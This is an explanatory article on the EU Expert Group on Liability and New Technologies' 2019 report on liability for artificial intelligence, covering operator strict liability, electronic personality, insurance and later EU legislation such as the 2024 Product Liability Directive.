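# The EU Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies and its 2019 report on artificial intelligence

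## The expert group, its task and its starting points

The European Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in 2018 to examine whether the law on compensation still works when software, robots and connected devices cause harm. One of the group's two halves, the New Technologies Formation, wrote *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report with 34 key findings, numbered [1] to [34], on who should pay for such harm and what the victim should have to prove. The findings are not binding, but the Commission traced the preparatory work for its AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal on proof in claims involving AI, back to the founding of the group. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which accompanied the proposal for a new Product Liability Directive, also lists the report among its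 sources.

The report deals with tort law, the rules on compensation for harm between parties, whether or not they have a contract with each other. Liability in Europe is ordinarily based on fault, which means a person pays for harm she caused intentionally or through lack of due care. Strict liability applies even without fault. In many countries the keeper of a car pays when its operation injures someone, however careful she was, and throughout the EU the producer of a defective product pays for injuries the defect causes. Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, liable for harm caused by a helper. The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact is not proven. It normally lies with the victim, who under fault liability must prove the damage, the careless conduct and the causal link between them. Under strict liability she does not have to prove carelessness, but she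 must still prove that the risk in question caused her harm or, in a claim against a producer, that the product was defective and the defect caused her harm.

### From a robotics resolution to an expert group

The European Parliament gave the political impulse with a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, adopted on 16 February 2017. Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots and AI, and raised the possibility of compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a special legal status for robots. The Commission sought expert advice before drafting legislation. As Digital Watch reported in *European Commission forms experts groups on AI and liability and new technologies*, it launched two calls for experts together, one for the liability group and one for a High-Level Expert Group on AI. On 25 April 2018 it published a staff working document, *Liability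 for emerging digital technologies*, alongside its policy paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The experts adopted the working document's term "emerging digital technologies", so their report covers blockchain and the Internet of Things (everyday devices that exchange data) as well as AI.

The experts date the group's start to March 2018, while some later articles give May. *EC Wants to Assemble Experts on New Technology* (2018), published in the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter, reported on 19 March that the Commission was looking for members until 30 April. So March fits the launch of the group, and May is probably when it could first have members. Both formations first met in June.

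The Commission gave the formations different tasks, according to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts for a group*, a notice from CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers. The department for industry managed the Product Liability Directive Formation, which was to advise on how the 1985 Product Liability Directive applied to traditional and new products. The departments for industry, digital policy and justice managed the New Technologies Formation, which was to help develop principles for adapting EU and national law.

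Private experts and representatives of governments and organisations sat on the Product Liability Formation, which first met on 8 June 2018. Freshfields' *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*, written by a lawyer who attended, describes the agenda as covering who is liable for a 3D-printed product, who bears the risk of defects that nobody could have foreseen, and whether consumers need help with proof. It also points out that the formation was helping to write guidance, which cannot change the burden of proof or a time limit laid down in the Directive.

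That formation published less than the other one. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in Mondaq's *European Product Liability Directive*, it had met four times by mid-2019, and its discussions had contributed to two Commission working papers, a concept paper for the guidance and a summary of the points on which the experts could not agree. The Commission had planned to issue the guidance by mid-2019, but it was delayed. Selandari, writing for a European industry association in *Orgalim comments on the draft guidance document on the Product Liability Directive*, expected it in the first half of 2020. In 2022 the Commission proposed to replace the Directive.

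### The New Technologies Formation at work

The Commission asked the New Technologies Formation whether existing liability rules suited the new technologies and still gave investors enough stability, and users enough trust, to encourage uptake. If not, the members could recommend changes and were not limited to existing legal instruments. However, they had to keep to liability outside contract and leave aside safety rules and technical standards. The exclusion of contract law matters because someone hurt by a smart-home system may have a contract claim against the firm that installed it. In some countries, such as Germany and Austria, that contract can sometimes protect family members and guests too. The experts acknowledged in [7] that contract law might already fill part of a gap, but they had no mandate to redesign it.

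The annex to the report lists sixteen members:

| Country | Members |
|---|---|
| Austria | Ernst Karner, Bernhard Alexander Koch |
| Austria/Germany | Christiane Wendehorst |
| Czech Republic | Alžběta Krausová |
| Denmark | Marie Motzfeldt |
| France | Nathalie Devillier |
| Germany | Georg Borges, Gerald Spindler |
| Greece | Eugenia Dacoronia |
| Ireland | Finbarr Murphy |
| Italy | Maria Lillà Montagnani, Ugo Pagallo |
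| Poland | Marlena Jankowska-Augustyn, Piotr Machnikowski |
| Spain | Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell |
| United Kingdom/United States | Ryan Abbott |

The annex does not give the members' professions, but the footnotes cite legal scholarship written or edited by Abbott, Karner, Koch, Machnikowski and Pagallo. Devillier uses the title of professor in a set of slides, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Academic lawyers evidently did much of the work. Two institutions from the Product Liability Formation, the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, attended as observers.

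Outsiders have had trouble checking the members' interests. Rosén Fondahn (2022), in *DOIs Members of Expert Group on liability and new technologies*, asked the Commission for the declarations of interest of the experts who served in a personal capacity. The group had closed by then, and its justice department refused, saying the declarations were personal data. She appealed, pointing out that the Commission had once published the same forms on its own register and had partly released those of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. None of this suggests that a member had a conflict of interest.

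The formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. Its members compared national laws and worked through six use cases with the help of technical specialists: self-driving cars, smart homes, blockchain and other distributed ledgers, autonomous healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors, and drones. The report came out on 21 November 2019. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, noted at the time that the experts recommended adjusting existing liability concepts rather than overhauling them completely, and that they left open how to write those adjustments into EU or national law.

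The High-Level Expert Group on AI was a different kind of body. In its *Call for Applications*, the European Commission planned for up to 30 members, including individuals, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and religious organisations. The Commission wanted them to write ethics guidelines on how people should build and use AI, make broad policy recommendations, and steer an online forum for anyone interested in AI policy. The liability experts had a narrower, more technical brief, and their report addresses who pays when something goes wrong despite such guidelines.

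Neither group could commit the Commission. The liability report carries a disclaimer that it reflects only its authors' views. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by the digital security trade association Eurosmart, reports that Dirk Staudenmayer, head of the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, addressed Parliament's legal affairs committee on 9 January 2020. He told the committee that the report was not the Commission's official line and that the Commission had no position on the matter yet, but that he expected an initiative on AI within months.

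### Why existing law might leave victims unpaid

Every Member State already had rules on whether accident victims could claim compensation, and the experts judged that these rules gave at least basic protection. The rules were mostly national. EU law had harmonised producers' liability for defective products, parts of the law on data protection and competition claims, and motor vehicle insurance, but it left most other questions of tort to each state, so the outcome of a claim for the same kind of accident could differ between states.

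The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies was worried about seven features of digital technology, listed in [1]: complexity, opacity, openness, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data, and vulnerability. Each may have grown only gradually, the group wrote in [2], but their combined effect is disruptive because tort law developed around human actors and single causes.

Complexity and opacity make it hard to find out what happened. A self-driving car may rely on other cars, a connected road and several cloud services, and a fault in any of them could cause a crash. An algorithm developed through self-learning may be open to testing, but its internal workings may be hard to understand. The experts give the example of a smoke detector that fails to go off. Bad wiring may be plain to see, but if the firmware is at fault, somebody has to analyse the code and its compatibility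 with the hardware, and the victim faces the expense of that analysis before she can tell whether her claim will succeed.

Openness means a product is never quite finished, since it keeps receiving updates and exchanging information with other systems. Dependence on data means it can go wrong because a sensor or an outside supplier delivered bad information, or none. Suppose a self-driving car hits a tree. The manufacturer may have designed it badly. The car may have misread correct data or received false data. A later update, perhaps from a different firm, may have introduced the error, or the owner may have failed to install an update that would have prevented the crash. The victim may be able to prove that the car hit the tree but not know whom to sue.

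Autonomy and limited predictability cause problems mainly for fault liability. A system that adjusts its own algorithms, or responds to a new situation in a way nobody programmed, may do damage even though its developer used the best knowledge available at the time. Releasing the system at all, or using it in that setting, might have been careless, but courts have few settled standards for judging either decision. Vulnerability is a further problem because hackers can enter through the same channels that let updates in, and the victim may never identify them.

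This account of how a claim can fail is persuasive, but it rests on comparative law and hypothetical cases, so it does not show how often claims fail. The experts wrote only that outcomes "may not always seem appropriate". In [3] they list several kinds of bad outcome. The loss may stay with the victim, or fall on a person who neither controlled the risk nor benefited from it. Litigation may be so expensive that victims cannot enforce their right to compensation in practice. The law may also treat similar cases differently merely because one involves a machine.

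### Functional equivalence

The remedy for that last kind of failure is the principle of functional equivalence, under which a victim should be no worse off because a machine did what a person or an older device used to do. The experts give the example of a hospital whose AI-based surgical robot malfunctions and injures a patient. The staff were not careless, because nobody could have foreseen the malfunction. A claim against the producer is difficult under the 1985 Directive, because the malfunction had nothing to do with the robot's condition on delivery. The patient may therefore get nothing. If a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have been vicariously liable, and the experts found this difference indefensible.

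The report uses the same reasoning throughout, to support strict liability for new machines as dangerous as those already subject to it, and producer liability for software that does a job physical parts once did. But because the standard is comparative, the victim of a machine gets only as much protection as the victim of a human helper would have had, and in tort that protection varies considerably between countries. A German employer can escape liability by showing due care in choosing and supervising the helper. An Austrian employer is generally liable only for a helper who was unfit for the task or whom the employer knew to be dangerous. Functional equivalence, if applied faithfully, carries these differences over to robots. It also leaves courts to decide what counts as misconduct by a machine, particularly one that is safer on average than the person it replaced.

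### One report for many technologies

This principle is too general to provide a rule for each device, and the experts did not want a single rule. In [4] they called it impossible to find one solution for the whole spectrum of risks, because the technologies and their dangers differ so much. A delivery robot on a pavement can injure any passer-by, while an industrial robot in a closed factory endangers a small group of workers, whom accident insurance may already cover. The experts therefore set out a range of tools, including strict liability, stricter duties of care, easier proof, insurance and compensation funds, and expected lawmakers to choose among them according to the risk.

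Critics reply that "AI and other emerging digital technologies" is hardly a category, since people tend to call whatever is newest AI and the technologies share no common trait. They differ in autonomy, for example. A robotic prosthesis should obey its wearer as closely as possible, a robot vacuum cleaner has a little independence, and neither raises the same concerns as a trading algorithm. The law has long had separate rules for medical malpractice, road traffic, financial intermediaries and nuclear accidents, and a doctor and a drone operator do not need the same regime just because both use AI. On this view, [4] rejects a universal solution in words, but the report brings it back in practice by sorting technologies chiefly into high and low risk.

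The criticism is fair about the report's usefulness, since a lawmaker who wants to know how to treat diagnostic software will find principles in it but no draft rule. It is less fair to what the experts recommended. The experts studied six separate fields, excluded most smart-home devices from strict liability, and wrote that legislators should ideally specify who is liable in which circumstances, with highly automated cars as their example. That leaves plenty of room for sector-by-sector legislation. But they maintained in [5] that comparable risks deserve similar rules, and a purely sectoral approach has no obvious way of guaranteeing that.

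### Should the machine itself be liable?

In 2017, Parliament asked the Commission to consider a form of "electronic personality" for robots, which could make the machine itself responsible when the responsible person is hard to find. The suggestion was tentative but still drew an open letter of protest. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected the idea in [8], concluding that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability.

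The experts' argument against legal personality for machines does not depend on whether machines think or deserve rights. They accepted that legal personality comes in many forms. Companies have it without having all the rights of a human being, and in theory the law could create a person that had only obligations. But such a person would have no assets with which to pay a victim, so somebody would have to fund the machine. Its funds would then cap what a victim could recover, and victims would try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the machine, as they do with underfunded companies. Letting the machine earn its own assets would raise the questions of whether it could own property and make contracts. The experts also thought that the problem legal personality would solve rarely arises, since harm from even a fully autonomous system can generally be traced to a risk that some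 existing person or company ought to bear. Where it cannot, they preferred new laws directed at individuals.

They illustrated the point with a fully autonomous car that is liable in place of its operator. Accident victims receive money only if someone has insured the car or given it assets, and it must first be decided who should do so. If the assets fall short, the victims have a strong incentive to seek compensation from whoever benefits from the car's operation. If the car can pay as much as existing liability and insurance would, its legal personality is only a formality. The experts confined this conclusion to liability and took no view on other questions, such as whether an AI could sit on a company's board.

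Some critics find the exclusion of legal personality too sweeping. They agree that machines are objects, but see personality as a legal device that could be practical for particular classes of technology, as it is for companies. The law could require such a system to be publicly registered and to have minimum capital and insurance. The firms that built and ran it would hold shares and take its income and losses in proportion. A victim could then sue one defendant and leave the firms to divide the cost among themselves.

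This exposes a weakness in the car example. The experts compared how much the victim would receive and saw no difference if the amounts were equal. But a victim benefits from not having to work out which of five firms caused the crash, even if the amount is the same. Still, legal personality is an elaborate way to provide that benefit. The experts suggested that one designated operator could be liable for each highly automated car, and that victims might claim directly against the insurer where the risks resemble those of road traffic. Either would give the victim a single defendant without creating a new kind of legal person, so the case for electronic personality would have to rest on some technology for which neither works.

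In 2020 the Commission published its own report on AI liability, and Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and a new Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive in 2022. The AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. In February 2025 the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, as LexisNexis reported in *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025), and it withdrew the proposal later that year.

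## When the operator of a technology should pay

If a machine cannot be liable, a person or company has to pay for the harm it does. For dangerous technologies, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies chose the operator, the person who benefits from running the technology and controls the risk of doing so. This operator would be strictly liable, meaning liable even without being at fault. An operator of less dangerous technology would pay for harm caused by her own carelessness and sometimes by the machine's failures. In both cases, the producer could also be liable if the product was defective.

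### Which technologies are dangerous enough

The experts thought a new technology should be subject to strict liability only if it was about as dangerous as cars and other things already subject to it. Under [9], strict liability is appropriate if, for example, a technology operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. Whether harm is significant depends on its likely frequency and severity together. A machine that often causes moderate injuries could therefore qualify, and so could one that rarely hurts anybody but sometimes kills. The experts did not say how to combine the two measures or where the threshold lies.

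In the experts' examples, vehicles and drones pass the test, as do delivery and cleaning robots of a certain weight and speed, at least where they can run into other people. Smart home devices typically fail it. Surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place may fail it too, since the few people they endanger can usually turn to a contract claim or workers' compensation, which a passer-by cannot. In another example, a robot carrying heavy components around a factory leaves its path because its sensors malfunction, goes out into the street and runs into a passer-by. The experts thought the passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving fault, even if motor liability law does not cover the robot.

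Strict liability might discourage companies from developing new technology. The experts accepted that lawmakers have to consider this, but thought that leaving liability unresolved discourages companies even more, because nobody can calculate or insure a risk whose legal consequences are unknown.

Critics make the same argument against [9]. "Significant" has no number attached, so a company may not learn which standard applies until a court decides after an accident. New products often have little accident data, and updates keep changing the product after the data is collected. Critics also doubt that location matters much. A smart home device can burn down a private house and kill guests who never agreed to the risk, and software that trades shares or reads medical scans can do serious damage without moving. A rule for significant harm also doesn't help people with small losses, who are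 the least likely to sue if they have to prove fault.

The uncertainty is a serious problem for any court that has to apply [9] directly, though it largely disappears if lawmakers list the technologies they mean. The point about trading software is weaker, because strict liability in Europe typically covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. Victims of a trading algorithm are therefore no worse off than victims of older technology. The house fire example is harder to answer, because a guest may have no more of a contract claim than a passer-by.

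### Building on national law

The experts believed that most Member States could largely implement their proposal by extending their existing strict liability rules, which vary widely. The Czech Civil Code has a general rule for particularly hazardous operations, where even due care cannot reasonably rule out serious damage in advance, and a court could apply it to a new kind of robot without new legislation. Austria has separate rules for particular risks, but its courts, unlike those in other countries with such rules, can extend them by analogy. French law makes the keeper of a thing liable for damage it causes, whatever the object or risk. Elsewhere, strict liability covers only a few narrow cases, and courts interpret fault broadly instead. Hardly any country had strict liability for operating software, apart from narrow rules for things like state databases.

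Academics have tried to find common ground in the Principles of European Tort Law, a model set of rules. Their general clause on strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities. National law can go further, and *Strict Liability in the PETL* points to many areas where most European countries do.

The Commission asked for a closer comparison of national laws. *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Geistfeld, Karner and Koch, 2023) compares them through three use cases. Karner and Koch, both former members of the New Technologies Formation, wrote the part on Europe, and Geistfeld covered the United States. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, the study aimed to find out how far national laws differ on damage caused by AI and where they leave gaps in protection. Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues date the manuscript to November 2020 and note that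 it quotes the experts' report repeatedly. The study is better read as a continuation of the experts' work than as an independent check on it.

### Who operates a self-driving car?

The case for making the owner of an ordinary car pay is simple. She decides when and where to drive, looks after the car, benefits from it and can easily insure it. The owner of a self-driving car still decides when to use it and enters the destination, but software chooses the route and speed, and the producer may handle maintenance.

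The experts discussed at length whether the producer should therefore be strictly liable for the car's operation, on top of its liability for defects. Human error used to cause the vast majority of accidents, but in future most will come from malfunctioning technology, which the producer can best prevent. But the owner still chooses to put the car on the road and directly benefits from it. And if the producer had to insure the car's operation, it would pass the cost on to owners through the price.

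The Expert Group concluded that "owner", "user" and "keeper" were no longer helpful categories. In [10], it replaced them with "operator", the person who controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from its use. Control ranges from simply switching the machine on to determining what it does. The more autonomous the machine, the less switching it on matters compared with shaping its algorithms through updates.

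A self-driving car often has two operators. The frontend operator primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, such as a private owner who takes the car shopping or on a business trip. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. It might be the manufacturer or another firm that supplies cloud navigation, updates the maps and driving software, and decides when the car needs maintenance. It also benefits, through the data it collects, the fees it charges or a purchase price that reflects years of expected support. A company that sells rides in a fleet it runs itself can be both operators.

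Under [11], strict liability falls on whichever operator has more control over the risks. The experts did not want to compare benefits, because it is hard to say whether a firm gains more from a car's data than the owner does from her trips. The frontend operator will very often have more control, but a firm may keep so much continuous control over a car it has sold that it makes more sense for the firm to pay. The same test applies to the victim's side under [28]. If two self-driving cars collide and one operator claims for her own losses, her car's part in the crash may reduce the claim.

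It is difficult for a victim to compare how much control each operator had, because she would have to learn about updates and cloud services before she knew whom to sue. The experts wrote that legislators should ideally name the liable operator. Cars at automation level 4 need no human driver under certain conditions, and those at level 5 need none anywhere. For these cars, the law could choose the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. That provider would take out the insurance and recover the premiums through its fees. If a car had several backend operators, one of them would have to be designated.

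Critics object that operator liability adds defendants while leaving the producer liable for defects. A crash victim might have claims against a producer, a backend firm and an owner, and end up suing the owner, who is easy to find but may have the least money. A registered operator would solve most of this problem for cars. The experts did not work out an equivalent for other technologies, so courts would have to compare each party's control case by case in disputes over those.

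Economic analysis offers another way to choose. A company that pays only when it is careless has a reason to fly its drones carefully, but no reason to ask whether a particular flight is worth the remaining risk. Strict liability makes it pay for the remaining accidents too, so it may skip flights of little value. But making someone liable does little for safety if she cannot influence how the machine behaves. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, assume that AI will not be fully autonomous in the foreseeable future, so the incentives of the people around it still matter. They argue that a frontend operator's liability should match her degree of control, which varies with the level of automation, and that only sector-by-sector rules can settle how far that liability extends. This supports the experts' focus on control, but it also suggests that [11] is a poor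 substitute for the specific legislation they preferred. The same reasoning suggests that the backend operator should be liable for a car with no human driver.

### Gaps in motor liability law

Victims of self-driving cars start from a better position than most, because EU law already requires motor insurance. In practice they claim from the insurer first, as the European Commission explained in its February 2020 report on the safety and liability implications of AI, and the insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The rules are the same for autonomous vehicles. But national law still decides whether anyone is liable to the victim, and the experts found gaps in it:

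| Country | Limits of the national regime |
|---|---|
| Malta | Liability for traffic accidents depends on fault |
| Poland | Collisions fall under fault liability, and strict liability excludes passengers carried for free |
| Spain | Property damage falls under fault liability |
| Italy | The traffic liability regime applies only if a driver is involved |
| Greece | Strict liability excludes passengers |
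| Netherlands | Strict liability excludes passengers, but insurers have agreed to pay them since April 2017 |
| Austria | Strict liability excludes people carried without the keeper's consent |

An owner hurt in a crash that involves only her own car gets no compensation under existing traffic liability rules. That seems reasonable if she caused the crash, but less reasonable if the car's software caused it.

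Many defences also assume a human driver. Some national laws excuse the liable person if the accident was unavoidable, and others do so if a third party intervened. Such a defence could leave a victim uncompensated when a hacker takes over the car or the road infrastructure sends it false signals. The experts recommended in [12] that lawmakers reconsider these defences, since the "driver" of a fully autonomous car is more like a passenger.

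Countries had already begun to deal with this in different ways. Germany deliberately kept the keeper's strict liability unchanged when it adapted its traffic law to automated vehicles. In Austria the vehicle owner is liable even when AI steers, according to the University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures*. France relied on its 1985 traffic accident law for trials of automated vehicles. That law is aimed at drivers and keepers, but it is unclear who the driver of an autonomous vehicle is, according to a commentary on JD Supra. A 2018 statute in the United Kingdom, then still a Member State, made the insurer liable, or the owner if the car was uninsured.

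### Lower-risk machines and the surgical robot

Operators of less dangerous technology would still have duties of care. Under [16], they would have to choose the right system for the task and for their own skills, monitor it and maintain it. Suppose an airline buys a plane whose autopilot may, in very exceptional circumstances, cause a crash unless the pilot switches off a new AI feature by hand. The airline would have to learn about the feature, monitor the plane and train its pilots, and the manufacturer would have to warn the airline.

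These duties also apply to operators who are strictly liable. If a retailer keeps flying its delivery drones in a storm that was forecast, and one falls on a passer-by, she can claim under both strict liability and fault. The fault claim may be worth making because compensation under strict liability is often capped.

Duties of care do not help a patient injured by an unforeseeable malfunction of a surgical robot. Under the experts' proposal [18], which applies the principle of functional equivalence, the hospital would be vicariously liable for the robot to the same extent as for a surgeon.

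Vicarious liability usually requires the helper to have done something wrong, so courts need a standard for judging robots. In [19], the experts proposed starting with the standard that applies to humans. A robot that makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made clearly fails it. Once machines prevent harm better than people do, a robot should instead be compared with comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the court has to decide whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as it might with an X-ray machine. The experts called this the most convincing answer but said they had not reached a final conclusion.

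Asking whether the hospital should have bought a better robot is very close to asking whether it chose carelessly, which is already a question of fault under [16]. The standard could also discourage hospitals from using safer machines, which the experts wanted to avoid. A hospital with an average robot might have to pay for a cut that would have been acceptable from a human surgeon. Limiting the comparison to machines the hospital could be expected to use reduces this problem but does not remove it.

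### Insurance and compensation funds

Liability is of little use to a victim if the operator cannot pay. Under [33], compulsory insurance becomes more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm is, and the less likely it is that the operator can compensate victims herself. Compulsory insurance has worked well for cars, and it also makes operators pay for accidents in advance through their premiums.

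The experts warned against automatically requiring insurance. Insurers traditionally price a risk from past claims, and a new technology has few or none. If the law requires insurance to run a machine and no insurer will offer it, the machine cannot legally be used. Capping liability can make a risk easier to insure, and the law could also accept other forms of financial security. Catastrophic risks may need a partnership with the state, as with nuclear power in the United States.

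Compensation funds have a much smaller role in the report [34]. The experts saw no need for new kinds of fund if the liability rules work properly. Where insurance is compulsory, they said a fund should pay for harm from uninsured or unidentified technology, as already happens with cars. They also suggested that people seriously injured by hackers could receive compensation in the same way as victims of violent crime, since the injured person may never find out who the hacker was.

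Critics broadly agree about insurance but think the experts paid too little attention to markets where it fails. Some technologies, perhaps including robotic aids for people with disabilities, have too few users to share the cost, or risks that are too hard to calculate. For these, critics prefer no-fault funds, possibly with public money and capped payments. The criticism is fair, because a cap alone does not help if the market is too small, and a small firm may have no other security to offer. But a fund that pays for every accident weakens operators' reason to prevent accidents, unless their contributions rise with their accident records.

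### The Commission and Parliament respond

The Commission's February 2020 report accompanied its White Paper on AI, a policy paper for public consultation. The report cites the experts on strict liability but does not commit the Commission to it. The Commission asked for views on whether AI applications with a "specific risk profile" needed strict liability like that for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants, and whether operators should have to take out "available" insurance. Limiting the duty to available insurance would address the experts' worry that compulsory insurance could block deployment. The Commission's examples also included services such as traffic management and power distribution, whereas the experts had concentrated on moving machines. The Commission did not say who should be liable. In a 2022 explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the experts who had co-written the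 2019 report concluded that the Commission had left more or less all approaches open.

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020/2014(INL)) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution includes a complete draft regulation, which Parliament asked the Commission to propose. It lists the experts' report among its sources, and some of its wording is very close to the report's.

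| Issue | The experts, 2019 | Parliament's draft, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend operator | Primarily decides on the use and benefits from it | Has a degree of control over the risk and benefits from the operation |
| Backend operator | Continuously defines features and provides essential support | Also provides data, but does not count as an operator if the 1985 Product Liability Directive already covers its liability |
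| Strict liability | For significant harm, typically in non-private spaces | For high-risk AI systems on an exhaustive list |
| Several operators | The one with more control is liable | All are liable for the full amount, then share the cost by degree of control |
| Cap | Same approach as for comparable risks | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for property damage or serious immaterial harm that causes economic loss |
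| Insurance | Compulsory where the risk justifies it | Compulsory for all high-risk systems |

The list would tell operators in advance which standard applied to them, but someone would still have to decide which systems to include. Parliament defined high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm that is random and "goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". This definition is hardly more precise than [9]. Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission then listed such a system, the listing would apply retroactively.

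Parliament's rule for several operators is better for victims, who could claim full compensation from any one of them without comparing degrees of control. But the exception for producers weakens this advantage when a self-driving car is privately owned. If the manufacturer is also the backend operator, it is liable only for defects under the 1985 Directive, which leaves the owner as the strictly liable operator. The experts had thought the backend operator might be the better one to pay.

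The caps are also low for accidents with many victims, because they apply to the combined claims from a single operation of a system. If a self-driving bus seriously injured twenty people, they would share €2 million, or €100,000 each on average, unless they had another claim, for instance against the producer.

For systems not on the list, Parliament proposed fault liability but presumed the operator to be at fault. The operator could avoid liability by proving that she had chosen a suitable system "for the right task and skills", put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all updates. These requirements follow [16] almost word for word, but the draft has no counterpart to [18]. Parliament mentioned hospital surgery as a contrast to high-risk uses, so a surgical robot would probably not be on the list, and a hospital that had done everything right would then not have to pay.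 If a hacker caused the harm and was untraceable or had no money, Parliament would make the operator pay, whereas the experts had suggested a public scheme for serious injuries. Parliament rejected an EU compensation fund paid for with public money, but encouraged Member States to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases.

The EU did not then adopt EU-wide strict liability for AI operators. The Commission's 2022 proposals covered producers' liability and rules of proof, and the proposed AI Liability Directive provided only for a later review of whether strict liability was needed. The Commission later announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive. In July 2025, after that announcement, Bertolini (2025) still called for strict liability for high-risk systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. He wanted each system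 to have a single responsible operator, so that victims would know whom to sue. He also urged the Commission to reconsider and strengthen its AI liability proposal, as CADE reported in *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*.

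## When the producer should pay

Unlike an operator, who pays because she ran a risky machine, a producer pays because the machine was defective. The experts could build on the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which already made producers liable for defects that injure people or damage consumers' property. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. But a producer does not pay for defects that arise after it puts the product into circulation.

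### Where the 1985 Directive struggles

According to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, the Commission evaluated the Directive in 2018 and found that it was still effective and contributed to consumer protection, innovation and product safety. In another report that year, the Commission acknowledged that some of the Directive's concepts fit new technology poorly. The drafters had in mind a physical object that a producer sells once and then no longer controls.

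The Directive defines products as movable objects and electricity. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted, and whether it mattered if the software was built into a device or downloaded later. Victims of a bad update faced a further problem, because the producer had added it after putting the product into circulation. It was also unclear whether a self-learning system's unpredicted decision was a defect. If it was, the producer could often use the development risk defence, which most Member States adopted. This defence frees a producer from liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers were also unsure whether deleted files counted as damaged property.

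Critics are less positive about the Directive than the 2018 evaluation was. They say it works for simple products such as raw materials, for very large losses such as those caused by medicines, and for disputes between sophisticated parties. In their view, people harmed by more advanced products seldom sue, and often rely on national contract or tort law when they do, because the Directive limits the damage they can claim and gives producers several defences. If the critics are right, adding software to the Directive won't help victims unless their claims also become worth bringing.

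One of those limits was a threshold of about €500 for property damage, which countries interpreted differently. A consumer with €600 of damage could claim all of it where the threshold was a minimum, but only €100 where it was a deductible. The 2024 Directive, which replaces the 1985 one, covers property damage of any amount, as Inside Privacy notes.

### Software as a product

Under [13], a producer should be strictly liable for defective products and components, whether physical or digital. The experts' examples of digital elements include a phone app that controls a device, a security update and a cloud navigation service. The experts relied on functional equivalence and on the original reasons for producer liability, which they thought still held. The producer profits from the product, can prevent defects, and can spread the cost of injuries over all buyers.

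The European Parliament and Council took up this recommendation in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Article 4 lists software as a product. It also treats a digital service as a component if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. The recitals, which are numbered explanations before the articles, add that software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. One of their examples of a digital service is live traffic data for a navigation system, which is very close to the experts' own example. Neither the articles nor the recitals cite the 2019 report, although the Commission had listed it as a source for its proposal.

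The lawmakers narrowed the idea in two places. The experts had written broadly of "defective digital content", but recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or a media file. A chatbot is software and therefore a product, but dangerous medical advice from it looks a lot like information, so a court will have to decide whether the advice shows a defect in the software. Article 2 also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a car manufacturer builds such software into its cars, the manufacturer is liable for its defects, not the volunteers who wrote it.

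The experts also worried that a victim may have nobody to sue in Europe if a software update comes directly from abroad. For ordinary goods from outside the EU, she can sue the importer. Article 8 adds the manufacturer's authorised representative and, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the goods. Distributors and some online platforms are liable if they fail to identify a responsible company within a month. But nobody imports or ships an app that a user downloads from a foreign developer's website. Unless the developer has a representative in the EU, the victim may still have only the developer to sue.

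### Faulty updates and missing ones

Under [14], producers should also be liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as they still control the updates. Suppose a self-driving car works properly when it is sold. Two years later, the manufacturer sends out an update that stops the car recognising cyclists in the rain, and it hits one. Under the 1985 Directive, the manufacturer could reply that the car was safe when it was sold, but under [14] it would have to pay.

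The experts treated a failure to act in the same way. Suppose hackers discover how to take over a model of internet-connected heater. The manufacturer is still obliged to provide security updates but sends none, and a hacker overheats one heater and burns down a house. The heater has not changed since the sale, but it is no longer as safe as people are entitled to expect. The producer is liable under [14] if the update was necessary for safety and the obligation to provide updates still applied. The experts noted that EU sales law had just adopted a similar rule, under which a seller must ensure that updates are provided for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect them.

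The 2024 Directive reaches the same result by limiting a defence. Under Article 11, a manufacturer normally escapes liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, such as software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under Article 7, courts must also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control. The manufacturers of the car and the heater would both have to pay, and under Article 13 the heater manufacturer could not reduce its share by blaming the hacker.

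Article 4 defines "control" broadly. A manufacturer has control if it supplies a component or update itself, consents to somebody else supplying it, or is merely able to supply updates. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smart television whose manufacturer presents it as including a video app. Although the buyer has to download the app from another company's website, the television manufacturer is liable for defects in the app, alongside its developer. Recommending certain brands of app would not be enough to establish control.

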